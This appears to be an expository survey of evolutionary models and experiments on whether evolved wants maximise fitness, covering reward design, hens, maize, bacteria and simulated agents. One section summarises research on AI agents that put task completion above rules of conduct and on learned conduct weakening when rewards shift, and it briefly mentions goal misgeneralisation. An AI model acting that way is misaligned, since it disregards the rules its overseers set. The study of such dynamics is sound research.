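A single liking for each good is sometimes not enough. A hunter who thinks today's hunt is too dangerous is probably right, because he can see the weather and the tracks. But he may well be wrong if he thinks food is plentiful enough to leave a steak uneaten safely, because years of plenty are poor evidence about whether there will be a famine next year. Suppose the best value of *y* for steak is 0.1 when he is deciding whether to hunt and 0.4 when the steak is on the table. Samuelson and Swinkels show that an animal can achieve both values with a liking of 0.1 for eating steak and a discomfort of 0.3 at leaving a visible steak uneaten.

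Such a person is open to temptation. He may eat the steak and feel that he would have been happier never entering the restaurant. He may also put the cashews back in the pantry before dinner, because leaving them alone is easy when he can't see them. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that this conflict helped our ancestors give their own beliefs the right weight in each situation, so it need not be an evolutionary mistake or a result of modern abundance. If they are right, his wants were at a fitness peak in the ancestral environment. But if he would rather not feel the temptation at all, they are not at a local maximum by his own standards.

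### Satisfaction that resets

People also want to do better than they did before and better than their neighbours. Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, explain both desires by treating happiness as a measuring instrument with limited precision. In the 2005 draft, they assume that happiness has a minimum and a maximum, and that an agent can't rank two options if their expected happiness is nearly the same.

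Suppose that happiness runs from 0 to 1 and that a gatherer can't notice a difference smaller than 0.05. If her happiness rises evenly from 0 for no fruit to 1 for 100 kilos, a tree that yields 12 kilos feels no better than one that yields 9. If it instead rises evenly from 0 at 5 kilos to 1 at 15 kilos, the two trees give her 0.7 and 0.4, and she easily picks the better one. But if she moves to a valley where trees yield 50 or 60 kilos, every tree gives her a happiness of 1, and she can't choose between them until the scale shifts upwards.

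In Rayo and Becker's basic model, the best scale concentrates all the change at a single benchmark. The agent is fully happy if she reaches it and unhappy if she doesn't, and the benchmark is the amount she could expect to get by doing her best. Past results help to predict that amount, which explains why people get used to what they have. So do the results of others who share the same conditions, which explains why people compare themselves with their peers. In one version, where each person's circumstances persist from year to year and a shared factor such as the weather affects everyone, the benchmark is

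own result last year + others' average this year − others' average last year

Suppose a woman and her neighbours each gather 30 baskets of fruit a year. Then the neighbours' average rises to 40 and stays there, while she still gathers 30. Her benchmark in the year of the rise is 30 + 40 − 30 = 40, so she is unhappy. The next year it is 30 + 40 − 40 = 30, and she is content again, although she still gathers less than they do.

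The agents in this model want to beat a benchmark for output, rather than to be fit. Rayo and Becker use "output" to stand for things like wealth, health, sex and the well-being of friends and kin. Success doesn't make the agents happier on average. Someone who always does her best still falls short of the benchmark whenever she has bad luck. If bad luck is as common as good, she is dissatisfied half the time, however much fruit she gathers over her life. On the outside-value reading with happiness as the value set, selection in this model makes happiness a better guide to choice without raising its average level.

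The all-or-nothing scale assumes that extreme happiness puts no burden on the body. If it does, the best scale is a smooth S-shaped curve, steepest near the benchmark. A more serious problem is that an agent who foresaw the benchmark being reset might work less this year to make next year's easier to meet. Rayo and Becker point to evidence that people underestimate how far they will adapt, which would prevent this. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, argue that such underestimation may be useful. If people choose by one utility function and experience the results by another, expected adjustments distort their choices less. In that case, selection favours people who are regularly wrong about how happy their choices will make them.

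### Preferences that others can see

The gatherer's happiness depended on her neighbours, but they had no reason to care what she wanted. In many other interactions, people do have a reason to care what others want. Suppose that two people play a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, they have 5 offspring each, and if both defect, they have 3 each. If only one defects, the defector has 7 and the cooperator has 2. Selfish people want as many offspring of their own as possible, so they always defect. Reciprocators would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit one, but they defect against anyone they expect to defect.

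If everyone can see what everyone else wants, two reciprocators who trust each other cooperate, and all other pairs defect. When one person in ten is a reciprocator, reciprocators average 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.2 offspring, while selfish people, who want only offspring, have 3. Reciprocators therefore spread. The economist Thomas Schelling had already observed that a commitment to act against one's own interest can benefit the person who makes it if others know about it. Economists later found the same effect when two firms compete by choosing how much to produce. A firm can make more profit if its rival knows that its manager's pay depends on sales as well as profit.

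If people can't see each other's preferences, reciprocators lose this advantage. Those who cooperate with strangers average 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.3 offspring, while selfish people average 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.4. Reciprocators who defect to protect themselves do no better than anyone else.

*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) proves two general results. When players can observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, which in this game means that both cooperate. When they can't, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium when payoffs are measured in fitness, which here means that both defect.

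Real people fall in between, since we can often guess what others want but can also be fooled. The lecture notes *Recent Developments in Evolution* point out that selection would also favour hybrids, which show the signs of one preference but have another. In the example, a selfish person who passed for a reciprocator would have 7 offspring from each encounter with a real one. The notes say that "all bets are off" once both preferences and their signs can evolve, and describe models of this kind as an open problem.

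### Homo moralis

Defection doesn't always win when preferences are private, because people don't meet at random. They deal with relatives, neighbours and people who grew up under the same influences, and these are more likely than strangers to share their preferences. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, measure this tendency by an index of assortativity, σ, which is the chance that someone with a very rare preference meets another person who has it. σ is 0 for people who meet at random and 1/2 for siblings, who may have inherited the preference from the same parent.

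Their main result concerns people whose utility is

u(x, y) = (1 − κ) · π(x, y) + κ · π(x, x)

Here *x* is what the person does, *y* is what her partner does, and π is her fitness payoff. The first term is her actual payoff. The second is the payoff she would get if her partner did the same as she does, and it represents a concern to do what would be right if everyone did it. The number κ (kappa) is her degree of morality. Alger and Weibull call a person with κ = 0 *Homo oeconomicus* and one with κ = 1 *Homo kantiensis*, after Kant.

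Suppose her partner defects, with κ = 1/2 and the same payoffs as in the last example. Cooperating is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 5 = 3.5 to her, and defecting is worth ½ × 3 + ½ × 3 = 3. She therefore cooperates, although she has fewer offspring than if she had defected. Her preference differs from altruism because the formula doesn't include her partner's payoff.

Alger and Weibull prove that when each preference leads to a unique best action, people whose κ equals σ can resist any rare newcomers who behave differently. The reason is that a newcomer who does *y* among residents who do *x* meets a fellow newcomer with probability σ and a resident otherwise. Her average payoff is therefore

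(1 − σ) · π(y, x) + σ · π(y, y)

This is the value a resident with κ = σ would assign to doing *y* herself. The residents have already chosen the action that maximises this value, so no newcomer can do better.

Siblings with κ = 1/2 settle on cooperating two thirds of the time in this game, which gives each of them about 4.56 offspring. A newcomer who always defects gets 5.67 when paired with a resident but only 3 when paired with a fellow newcomer, averaging 4.33. A newcomer who always cooperates averages 4.5. Under the same formula, siblings in the first section's Hawk–Dove game play Hawk in about 15 per cent of encounters, compared with about 45 per cent for strangers.

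People who want only their own offspring can survive selection, depending on the game and on σ. In this prisoner's dilemma, they survive whenever σ is below 1/4, because people with κ = σ would defect too. They also survive when nobody's payoff depends on what others do. In a game where people contribute to a shared good and their costs rise with each contribution, people with some morality can outbreed them whenever σ is positive.

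The theorem constrains behaviour more tightly than preferences. Alger and Weibull exclude from their stability claim any newcomer who acts just like the residents. A person who simply enjoyed cooperating two thirds of the time would have as many offspring as one who followed the formula, so selection within a single game can't favour either. The model also takes σ as given and doesn't allow for choice of partners, although people do choose their friends.

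### When all copies share the same risk

Expected offspring is a good measure of success when each individual runs its own risks, but it can fail badly when a whole lineage faces the same risk at once. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, preprint, 20 November 2026) analyses such a case by applying Brennan and Lo's 2011 model to AI agents that can either complete an assigned task or follow a rule of conduct when the two conflict.

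In their example, the environment rewards the task action in 80 per cent of generations and the conduct action in the other 20 per cent. All copies of an agent face the same state in any generation. A copy that took the rewarded action leaves *m* copies, and a copy that took the other action leaves none. If a share *f* of the lineage takes the task action, the lineage grows by a factor of *m* × *f* in a task generation and *m* × (1 − *f*) in a conduct generation. Its long-run growth rate, measured in natural logarithms, is

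ln m + 0.8 ln f + 0.2 ln (1 − f)

This is highest when *f* is 0.8. The table shows the growth over five generations when *m* is 2. Four of the generations reward the task and one rewards conduct.

| Share taking the task action | Chance that a copy succeeds | Growth over five generations | Log growth lost per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | × 1.00 | 0.19 |
| 80% | 68% | × 2.62 | 0 |
| 95% | 77% | × 1.30 | 0.14 |
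| 100% | 80% | dies out | infinite |

The third row shows that a modest-looking departure from the 80/20 mixture can greatly reduce a lineage's long-run growth. Leaving out ln *m*, which is the same for every mixture, the formula gives about −0.50 for the 80/20 mixture and −0.64 for the 95/5 mixture. The difference of 0.14 per generation compounds, so after 100 generations the 95/5 lineage would typically be about a millionth the size of the 80/20 lineage, even though each of its copies had a better chance of success.

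A copy that wanted to maximise its own expected number of descendants would always take the task action. A lineage of such copies dies out in the first conduct generation, which arrives after five generations on average. The lineage that grows fastest divides its copies between actions in the same proportions as the rewards, which is called probability matching. This protects the lineage against dying out, just as the seeds in the first section that wait in the soil protect a plant's lineage against drought.

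The result depends on strong assumptions. States must be independent from one generation to the next, and the lineage must be large enough to divide its copies in exact shares. If each copy faced its own separate state, the risks would average out and always taking the task action would be best. If the state is common to all copies in a random half of generations and separate for each copy in the rest, Brennan and colleagues find that the best share is 0.88. The result also depends on the all-or-nothing outcomes. If the rewarded action left two copies and the other left one, a lineage that always took the task action would grow fastest even with a fully shared state.

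Brennan and colleagues then compare three ways for an agent to settle the conflict. An agent that always does the task thrives in a test environment that checks only for completion, but its lineage dies out once conduct counts. An agent with fixed weights on task and conduct becomes almost certain to do the task if the stakes are high enough, even in situations where people never reward doing so. The third agent keeps count of what the environment has rewarded in each situation and acts in proportion. With enough experience, its behaviour matches the rewards.

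That behaviour can change again when the rewards do. Suppose such an agent starts out evenly balanced and then spends 100 generations in an environment that rewards only conduct. It would then take the task action about 1 per cent of the time. If the environment then rewarded only the task, that share would rise to 34 per cent after 50 generations and to half after 100. If the first period had lasted 1,000 generations, returning to half would also take 1,000. A built-in prohibition would not weaken in this way, but experience could not correct it if it were mistaken.

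The theorems follow from the assumptions, but the only experiments in the preprint use small neural networks. Brennan and colleagues say that these don't establish that the same mechanisms operate in deployed language models. (Companion papers by Lo and Zhao examine how selection by people shapes populations of AI agents.)

### Why the best wants depend on the environment

When agents have limited information, the wants that maximise their fitness are mostly for things they can recognise quickly, such as food, sex or a better result than last year's. How strong each want should be depends on the agent's surroundings, as a variation on Samuelson and Swinkels's example shows. If the animal keeps making the same random guesses about its chances without food, but the true chance, *q*, changes, the best liking for food is 1 − 2*q*.

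| True chance of success without food | Best liking for food (y) |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | +1/3 |
| 1/2 | 0 |
| 2/3 | −1/3 |

It is best for the animal to enjoy eating when going without food is dangerous, and to mildly dislike it when going without is fairly safe, so neither attitude belongs on a permanent list of what evolved agents want. The best degree of morality also changes with circumstances. If people who used to deal mainly with siblings began to deal mainly with strangers, σ would fall from 1/2 towards 0, and the best rate of cooperation in Alger and Weibull's prisoner's dilemma would fall from two thirds to zero.

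Some wants adjust within a lifetime, as the gatherer's benchmark does when she moves to a richer valley. But an inherited mechanism for adjusting wants responds only to certain changes, and selection could favour it only if such changes had affected fitness in the past. A want that is fixed at birth adjusts only through selection, over generations. If *q* rose from 1/3 to 2/3, an animal that kept the liking for food that was best in the old environment would succeed about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for an animal with the new best value.

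## Experiments with crops, hens, microbes and simulated agents

The economic models identify the wants that would leave an agent with the most offspring, but they don't show a population acquiring them. Experimenters can watch selection if their subjects breed quickly or live inside a computer. In some experiments a breeder scores the candidates by a preset measure, and in others the candidates reproduce without being scored. Maize and bacteria have no wants, so experiments on them are evidence only about peaks and how long populations take to reach them. Hens do have temperaments, and some simulated agents inherit goals that we can compare with their fitness.

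### A century of selection on maize

In 1896 C. G. Hopkins of the University of Illinois began breeding maize for the composition of its kernels. He and his successors developed four lines, for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein. In each generation they analysed the kernels and planted seed from the ears with the most, or the least, oil or protein. By 2005 they had completed 106 generations of selection for high oil and 105 for high protein (Dudley 2007, *From Means to QTL*).

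The lines had moved far apart long before that. *Illinois chemical strains*, a newsletter report from around the fiftieth generation, gives these averages:

| Line and substance measured | 1947 | 1948 | 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-oil line, oil | 13.45% | 14.25% | 15.36% |
| Low-oil line, oil | 0.76% | 1.04% | 1.01% |
| High-protein line, protein | 19.24% | 19.14% | – |
| Low-protein line, protein | 5.11% | 5.50% | – |

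If selection ever brings a population to a maximum of a named value set, it should do so here, because the breeders chose the measure beforehand and applied it for over a century. Yet Dudley found that by 2005 only the low lines had reached a limit, while the high lines were still responding to selection. The limit is not very surprising for oil, since a kernel that is 1 per cent oil can't lose much more.

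After 116 cycles the high-protein line also seemed to have stopped responding to selection, but the nitrogen content of its grain, which reflects protein, varied as much as before. So a halt doesn't show that a line has run out of better variants. The remaining differences may not be heritable, or the plants richest in protein may produce less viable seed, in which case natural selection would be cancelling out the breeders' choices.

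It was also hard to predict how much selection would change a line. *Predicted and Actual Responses During Long-Term Selection for Chemical Composition in Maize* (Leng, 1961) compared 61 generations of results with earlier predictions. Extending the existing trend gave seriously inaccurate answers in at least 9 of 12 cases. But predictions for the high-oil line were very accurate when Leng based them on the physical parts of the kernel that determine its oil content.

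Most of a maize kernel's oil is in the germ, the part that grows into a new plant. Breeders who select for oil therefore also tend to select for larger germs, without naming them as a goal, and this leaves less room for the starchy tissue around the germ. To use invented numbers, a germ that makes up 10 per cent of the kernel and is 40 per cent oil contributes oil equal to 4 per cent of the kernel. If the germ grows to 20 per cent of the kernel and becomes half oil, it contributes 10 per cent. *Maize selection passes the century mark*, written after 103 cycles of selection, describes nine related populations with extreme grain composition and "a host of correlated traits". Someone who valued maize for its starch might well have thought that the high-oil line was getting worse every decade.

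### Hens chosen by the cage

Egg producers often keep several hens in one cage, where they peck each other, sometimes fatally. Breeding from the best individual layers may make this worse. In the invented example below, four hens share a cage. A peaceful hen lays five eggs a week, minus one for each pecker among her cage-mates. A pecker lays one more egg than a peaceful hen would in her place, because she gets more of the feed.

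| Peckers in the cage | Eggs per pecker | Eggs per peaceful hen | Eggs per cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5 | 20 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 18 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| 4 | 3 | – | 12 |

The hen that lays the most eggs is a pecker with three peaceful cage-mates. A breeder who selects individual hens will choose those like her, and if pecking is heritable, cages will move towards the bottom row. This is the prisoner's dilemma again. Selecting whole cages instead favours the top row.

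Muir (1996), in *Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages*, describes an experiment begun in 1982 with White Leghorns. Muir housed each sire's family together in a multiple-bird cage and then kept or rejected the family as a whole. In the second generation, 68 per cent of the hens died within a year. By the sixth, annual mortality was 8.8 per cent, similar to that of unselected hens living alone.

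The breeders selected for survival and egg production (Craig and Muir, 1996) and did not score temperament. Hester, Muir and colleagues (1996) report that the selected hens also lost fewer feathers in shared cages. Since pecking is a major cause of feather loss, this suggests that aggression fell, though the evidence is indirect. In cages where hens can kill each other, a gentler bird helps her cage-mates survive, and her relatives' record of survival and egg production then determines whether her family breeds.

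The figures of 68 and 8.8 per cent come from different generations of a single line, and the unselected hens lived in a different kind of cage, so Muir's figures alone don't isolate the effect of selection. The companion studies improved on this by putting selected, unselected and commercial hens in both kinds of cage. Craig and Muir left the birds' beaks intact, although farmers often trim them to limit injuries.

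We also can't tell from the experiment whether selecting cages works better than selecting individuals because the hens lived together or because they were related. Each cage held relatives, who tend to share genes for pecking or for restraint. If a breeder filled cages with unrelated birds, peaceful hens would more often be kept or rejected along with peckers, so selecting the best cages would spread genes for restraint less efficiently.

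Of all the work with living organisms here, Muir's comes closest to an experiment on values. It suggests that selection can change how animals treat each other when success depends on the group. Fewer hens also died, which is an improvement by an outside value set, but this doesn't show that the hens were happier. A bird might survive in a crowded cage because she is content or because she has become too passive to fight, and measurements of deaths, eggs and feathers don't distinguish between the two.

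### Bacteria in a constant environment

In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a common ancestor and fed them glucose. Every day, someone transfers 1 per cent of each culture to fresh broth without choosing particular cells. The bacteria then multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 doublings. Researchers measure changes in fitness by thawing frozen ancestors and growing them in competition with their descendants, but the results do not affect which cells are transferred.

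Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, examined the first 50,000 generations. Fitness rose quickly at first and then more slowly, as it would if the populations were nearing a peak. But the data fitted a power law, a curve that flattens without ever reaching a ceiling, better than a hyperbola, which levels off. The power law has the form

average fitness = (1 + b × generations)^a

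where *a* and *b* are constants and the ancestor's fitness is 1. The two kinds of curve can be hard to tell apart. The table takes *a* as 0.1 and *b* as 0.005, which gives fitness values of roughly the observed size, and compares them with a hyperbola that I have matched at 10,000 and 50,000 generations.

| Generations | Power law | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| 50,000 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
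| 100,000 | 1.86 | 1.79 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.34 | 1.84 |

The stronger evidence against a ceiling is that the bacteria later exceeded the limits predicted by hyperbolas fitted to the early data. More than 1,100 further fitness measurements extended the record to 60,000 generations and also favoured the power law. (The populations had passed 75,000 generations by 2022.) But a good fit over 60,000 generations doesn't prove that fitness would rise for ever, and the project's website, The LTEE, says only that it may.

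Wiser and colleagues also derived the power law from two processes. One is clonal interference. Bacteria in these flasks don't exchange genes, so when two helpful mutations arise in different cells, their lineages compete and one mutation is usually lost. The other is diminishing returns, in which the same mutation helps a fitter cell less. But *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that a slowing fitness curve alone does little to distinguish between explanations, and that even models without direct interactions between mutations can produce one. The curve therefore doesn't show whether the bacteria are on one of Kaznatcheev's hard landscapes.

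Even the environment was not quite constant, because the bacteria changed it. After about 31,000 generations, cells in one population began to feed on citrate, a chemical additive that had been in the broth from the start. Nobody had set this as a goal, and it gave the other cells in that flask new competitors.

On the fitness reading, Lenski's experiment shows that populations of many millions of bacteria, under nearly constant conditions, can still be short of a local maximum after 50,000 generations. For humans, 50,000 generations would take more than a million years, in smaller populations and a less stable environment. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the bacteria started in a new environment, whereas many human traits had a long history of selection behind them. The experiment also doesn't show how far below a peak any human want might be. But its results make it hard to assume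 that time alone will have brought a trait to its peak.

### When slower replicators win

Digital organisms are short computer programs that copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for processing time. In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates leads to survival of the flattest*, Wilke and colleagues (2001) used them to test whether the fastest replicator always wins. They took 40 ancestral programs and evolved two populations from each, one with four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the pairs, the most common program from the low-mutation population copied itself at least one and a half times as fast as its counterpart. The researchers then made the two programs in each of these pairs compete at various mutation rates. In all 12 cases, the slower program won once the rate was high enough.

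Caltech's account of the work explains this with two peaks, one high and narrow and the other lower and broader. Most mutations are harmful on the narrow peak but make little difference on the broad one. As an invented example, suppose two programs each have 100 instructions. The fast one makes 2 copies per unit of time, but an error in any of 90 instructions ruins a copy. The slow one makes 1.5 copies, and only 30 of its instructions are critical.

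| Chance of error per instruction | Working copies, fast program | Working copies, slow program |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.67 | 1.41 |
| 0.8% | 0.97 | 1.18 |

The fast program does better until the error rate reaches about 0.48 per cent. Above that, the slow one leaves more working copies, and at 0.8 per cent the fast program can't replace itself.

Selection here favours the group of related programs with the highest replication rate, averaged over all its members, including the slightly altered copies. The winning population is on the lower of the two peaks if we draw the landscape using each program's own copying speed, but on the higher one if we use the number of working copies. So anyone who claims that selection maximises fitness has to say which measure they mean, as with the seeds that wait in the soil.

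These programs have no wants either, but the same reasoning could apply to wants. A strong fear might be best for an animal whose other traits are exactly right, but disastrous for one with a slightly different temperament. If mutations often altered temperament, a milder fear could spread instead, even though the best-adapted animal would do better with the strong one. Whether this matters in practice depends on the mutation rate, because the faster replicator wins when nearly every offspring is an accurate copy.

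### Agents that inherit goals and learn

Selection can shape an animal's wants separately from its behaviour only if the two are separate in the animal. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, built simulated agents with this separation. The agents live on a grid with plants to eat, trees to shelter in, walls and carnivores. Each agent has two small neural networks. The action network controls the agent's movement, and learning changes it during the agent's life. The evaluation network rates how good the current situation is. The agent inherits this network from its parents, with mutations, and it stays fixed for life.

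The agent learns from changes in its own ratings. If it steps north and the rating of its situation rises from 0.4 to 0.6, it becomes more likely to step north in similar situations, and less likely if the rating falls. Nothing checks whether the rating is sensible, so an agent that inherited a high rating for being near carnivores would learn to approach them and would probably die before reproducing. Selection therefore acts on goals through what the agents learn to do in pursuit of them.

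Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together kept populations alive more successfully than either did alone. They also ran one well-adapted population far past the original time limit, and it eventually died out.

The original paper gave few of the settings and no statistical tests. *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, 2026) rebuilt the simulated world with published code and ran each kind of agent through 4,000 trials. Each trial ended when every agent had died or after 2,000 steps.

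| Type of neural agent | Average length of trial | Trials that reached step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 steps | 479 |
| Learning only | 1,015 steps | 347 |
| Fixed network, no learning or evolution | 905 steps | 133 |
| Random movement | 864 steps | 132 |
| Evolution only | 837 steps | 92 |

As in the original work, combining learning and evolution beat either alone. But the combination's lead over learning alone was only about 60 steps, and populations that evolved without learning did worse than agents moving at random. Hardware limits led Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo to cap runs at 2,000 steps, which may have given selection too little time to improve anything.

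They also tried agents that used short lists of adjustable if-then rules instead of neural networks. These populations lasted 1,277 steps on average with both learning and evolution, and 1,149 with learning alone. Changing how the agents were built thus made more difference than adding evolution to learning. An agent's fitness depends on more than the quality of its inherited goals, so a population may thrive with mediocre goals or die out with good ones.

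### The best reward for a limited forager

What goals should such agents inherit? Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a precise problem. They begin with a learning agent, a range of environments it may be born into, and a function *F* that gives a fitness to each possible life history. A reward function *r* determines what the agent finds rewarding. The optimal reward function is

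r* = the r that maximises the average of F(h)

where *h* is the history that results when the agent learns with *r*, and the average is over environments and chance events. One candidate is the fitness-based reward, which simply pays the agent whenever its fitness goes up. Since this is on the list, the optimal reward can never produce less fitness than it does. The open question is whether another reward can produce more.

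In one of their environments, three corridors run from left to right and connect only at the left. A worm sits at the right-hand end of one of them. A bird can see the worm only when standing on the same square. Each time the bird eats a worm, the bird's fitness rises by one and a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird lives for 10,000 steps.

The bird learns by counting what has followed each action, then plans with those frequencies. It assumes its current observation contains everything relevant, so it ignores which corridors it has just visited. It also assumes an action it has never tried would leave it where it is.

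Suppose the bird gets the fitness-based reward, which is 1 for eating and 0 for everything else. It wanders at random until it finds a worm, say at the end of the top corridor. It eats the worm and records that entering that square led to one. It leaves and enters again, but the square is empty. Its estimated chance of finding a worm there falls from 1 in 1 to 1 in 2, and later to 1 in 3 and 1 in 4. The estimate never reaches zero, which is the bird's estimate for everywhere else. So the bird keeps going back to the top corridor, while the new worm stays in one of the other corridors until it is eaten.

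Singh and colleagues then added a reward for novelty, equal to 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. If it did so one step ago, the novelty reward is zero. Two steps ago gives 0.5 and ten steps ago gives 0.9. A search over different weights for eating and novelty produced these results, averaged over 200 sampled environments:

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten per lifetime |
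|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The best reward weights novelty nearly seven times as heavily as eating, so the bird soon stops repeating the same trip into the top corridor and looks in the others. It eats almost 400 times as many worms as the bird rewarded only for eating. Even moving at random works better than this fitness-only reward.

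This depends on the bird's limitations. By a rough count of the distances, a bird that remembered where it had just looked would need only about nine steps per worm and could eat about 1,150 worms in a lifetime. A liking for novelty might well distract such a bird. Singh and colleagues cite Samuelson and Swinkels, in whose work a liking for food likewise corrects for an agent's poor information. The novelty reward only partly makes up for the bird's limitations, since the bird still gets barely a third of the worms available.

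In a second environment, an agent had to open boxes to get food, but for the first half of its life the boxes were empty. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions. The best one made opening a box mildly attractive to a hungry agent, so it spent its early life playing with the boxes and was ready when food appeared. Some other reward functions led agents to keep the boxes open more of the time, but those agents often failed to stop and eat. So there was a best strength for the liking, as a peak of fitness requires.

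The results in both environments support the fitness reading for wants other than the want for fitness. But they come from a computer search rather than an evolving population. The researchers wrote down *F* and used it to compare reward functions, so they learned which wants would be favoured, but not whether mutation and selection would produce them. The best reward function is also best only for the range of environments in the search. If the boxes stayed empty for good, an agent that liked opening them could keep opening them without any benefit. (AI researchers call a similar failure in trained systems goal misgeneralisation.) *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) starts from this difficulty, since the behaviour an agent needs to survive in an open world may change greatly over time.

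### Evolution without any reward

Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, removed both the reward function and the fitness score. Their largest simulations have more than 60,000 agents on a grid of over a million squares. An agent needs water, energy and a material called biomass. Once it has gathered enough, it can create a child with a slightly altered copy of its neural network. The agents don't learn, so behaviour changes only as some networks leave more copies than others. Most runs last two million steps, unless the population dies out sooner.

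The first agents had random networks. In one run, all those that started on dry land had died of thirst by step 5,000, while those in the water multiplied on the plentiful food there. As the agents ate that supply, food on land became more important, which changed which behaviours were useful. Agents with a built-in compass evolved to make long trips inland and back to the water. Those that could see nearby squares became better at foraging and at attacking other agents, whose resources they could then eat. These behaviours appeared more reliably in larger worlds.

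The simulation is closer to natural selection than Singh's search is, because reproduction alone determines which agents become common. But it is harder to say what its agents want. Singh's forager has an explicit reward function, which can be compared with the number of worms it eats. An agent in the simulation has only a network that turns its present sensations into probabilities for each action, with no memory and no separate record of what counts as good. An agent that walks inland might be heading for food in some useful sense, or it might have a habit of walking north when it has plenty of water. Moving the food to the south would help distinguish the two.

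## Field and demographic data on animals and people

Researchers can copy and score simulated agents at will, but with wild animals and people they mostly have to infer how selection is acting from records of who survives and who has offspring. For most animal traits, these records don't show how close a population is to a fitness peak. They are more informative about people in rich countries, who have far fewer descendants than they could.

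### Selection gradients in the wild

To measure selection on a trait, biologists record the trait and the reproductive success (or only the survival) of many individuals. They divide each individual's success by the population average to get its relative fitness, then fit a straight line to relative fitness against the trait. The slope of that line is the selection gradient, β. If β is positive, individuals with more of the trait tend to have higher fitness. A second gradient measures curvature, and if it is negative, that suggests fitness falls on both sides of some best trait value.

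Since traits come in different units, biologists usually multiply the slope by the trait's standard deviation or by its mean. *Parasite management in aquaculture exerts selection on salmon louse behaviour* does both for the probability that a young salmon louse is swimming at a depth of 10 metres. Across 37 families, the mean was 0.61 and the standard deviation was 0.125. If the raw slope were 2, β would be 0.25 when scaled by the standard deviation, so a louse one standard deviation above average would be 25 per cent fitter than the average louse. Scaling by the mean would instead give a β of 1.22, which makes the same selection look much stronger.

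*Trade‐off between fecundity and survival generates stabilizing selection on gall size* summarises a 2001 review by Joel Kingsolver and colleagues of 63 studies of selection in the wild. They found that directional selection, which favours more or less of a trait, was typically weak, though a minority of estimates were strong. Selection through the number of offspring tended to be stronger than selection through survival. In the gall study, the selection gradient for larger galls through the number of offspring was 0.74, more than four times the average in the review. But because of a trade-off with survival, selection overall worked against both very small and very large galls, so counting only offspring would have been misleading.

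Selection against extremes also seems to be weak in most wild populations. If fitness follows a bell curve around the best value of a trait, a wider curve means that a given deviation reduces fitness less. *Assortative mating for reproductive timing affects population recruitment and resilience* gives a typical width of three to four standard deviations of the trait in natural populations, and perhaps one to two in harvested populations. An animal one standard deviation from the best value loses 3 to 5 per cent of its fitness if the width is three or four, and 39 per cent if the width is one.

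### Why weak selection is ambiguous

A population near the top of a steep hill and a population far down a gentle one can have the same gradient. If the trait is normally distributed and fitness follows a bell curve, then

β = distance from the best value / (width² + 1)

with the distance and the width both in standard deviations of the trait. The table shows how far the average animal is from the best value when β is 0.1.

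| Width of the fitness curve | Distance from the best value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.7 |

We therefore also need to know the width to locate the peak, and curvature is often hard to measure. In wild Atlantic salmon, *Evolutionary stasis of a heritable morphological trait in a wild fish population* found a gradient of 0.23 for body size in females, but no clear curvature. Even with 1,185 females, the plausible values for the gradient ran from 0.08 to 0.34. For the 302 males, they ranged from negative to positive, so the males may have been under no consistent selection, or the sample may have been too small to detect it. Field studies of this size cannot detect an advantage of one part in ten thousand, though selection can act on an advantage that small in a large population.

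Body size in the salmon is heritable and larger females seemed to do better, yet the population did not evolve to be larger. One possible reason is that size and success share a cause that parents don't pass on, such as plentiful food in early life. *The ‘algebra of evolution’* looked for this pattern in wild birds by estimating one gradient from their actual body mass and another from the part of it due to genes. The first was 0.108 and the second −0.025, but the estimates were too uncertain to establish a difference, although the first was larger in 96 per cent of the statistical samples. If the difference is real, the positive gradient is no evidence that selection was making the birds heavier, or that they were below their best weight.

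The meta-analysis *Are heritability and selection related to population size in nature* found no relationship between population size and the strength of selection, though one might expect steeper gradients in small populations because drift carries them further from their peaks. Perhaps drift matters less than moving optima do, or perhaps the measurements are too noisy to show its effect. Either way, weak selection in the wild is not good evidence that most traits are at a local maximum of fitness.

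### Family size and the number of descendants

Family size is a more promising trait to test because it is closely connected to fitness. Larger families are not always better, since parents have to divide food and care among their young. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues point out in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (2002) that many birds adjust how many eggs they lay to suit conditions, in ways that tend to maximise the number of surviving young over a lifetime.

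People in some earlier societies may also have been close to a local maximum of fitness. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* used church registers to follow three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and found evidence of a trade-off between how many children a woman had and how well those children survived and reproduced. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, cite some disputed evidence that family sizes in traditional societies are near a local optimum for fitness.

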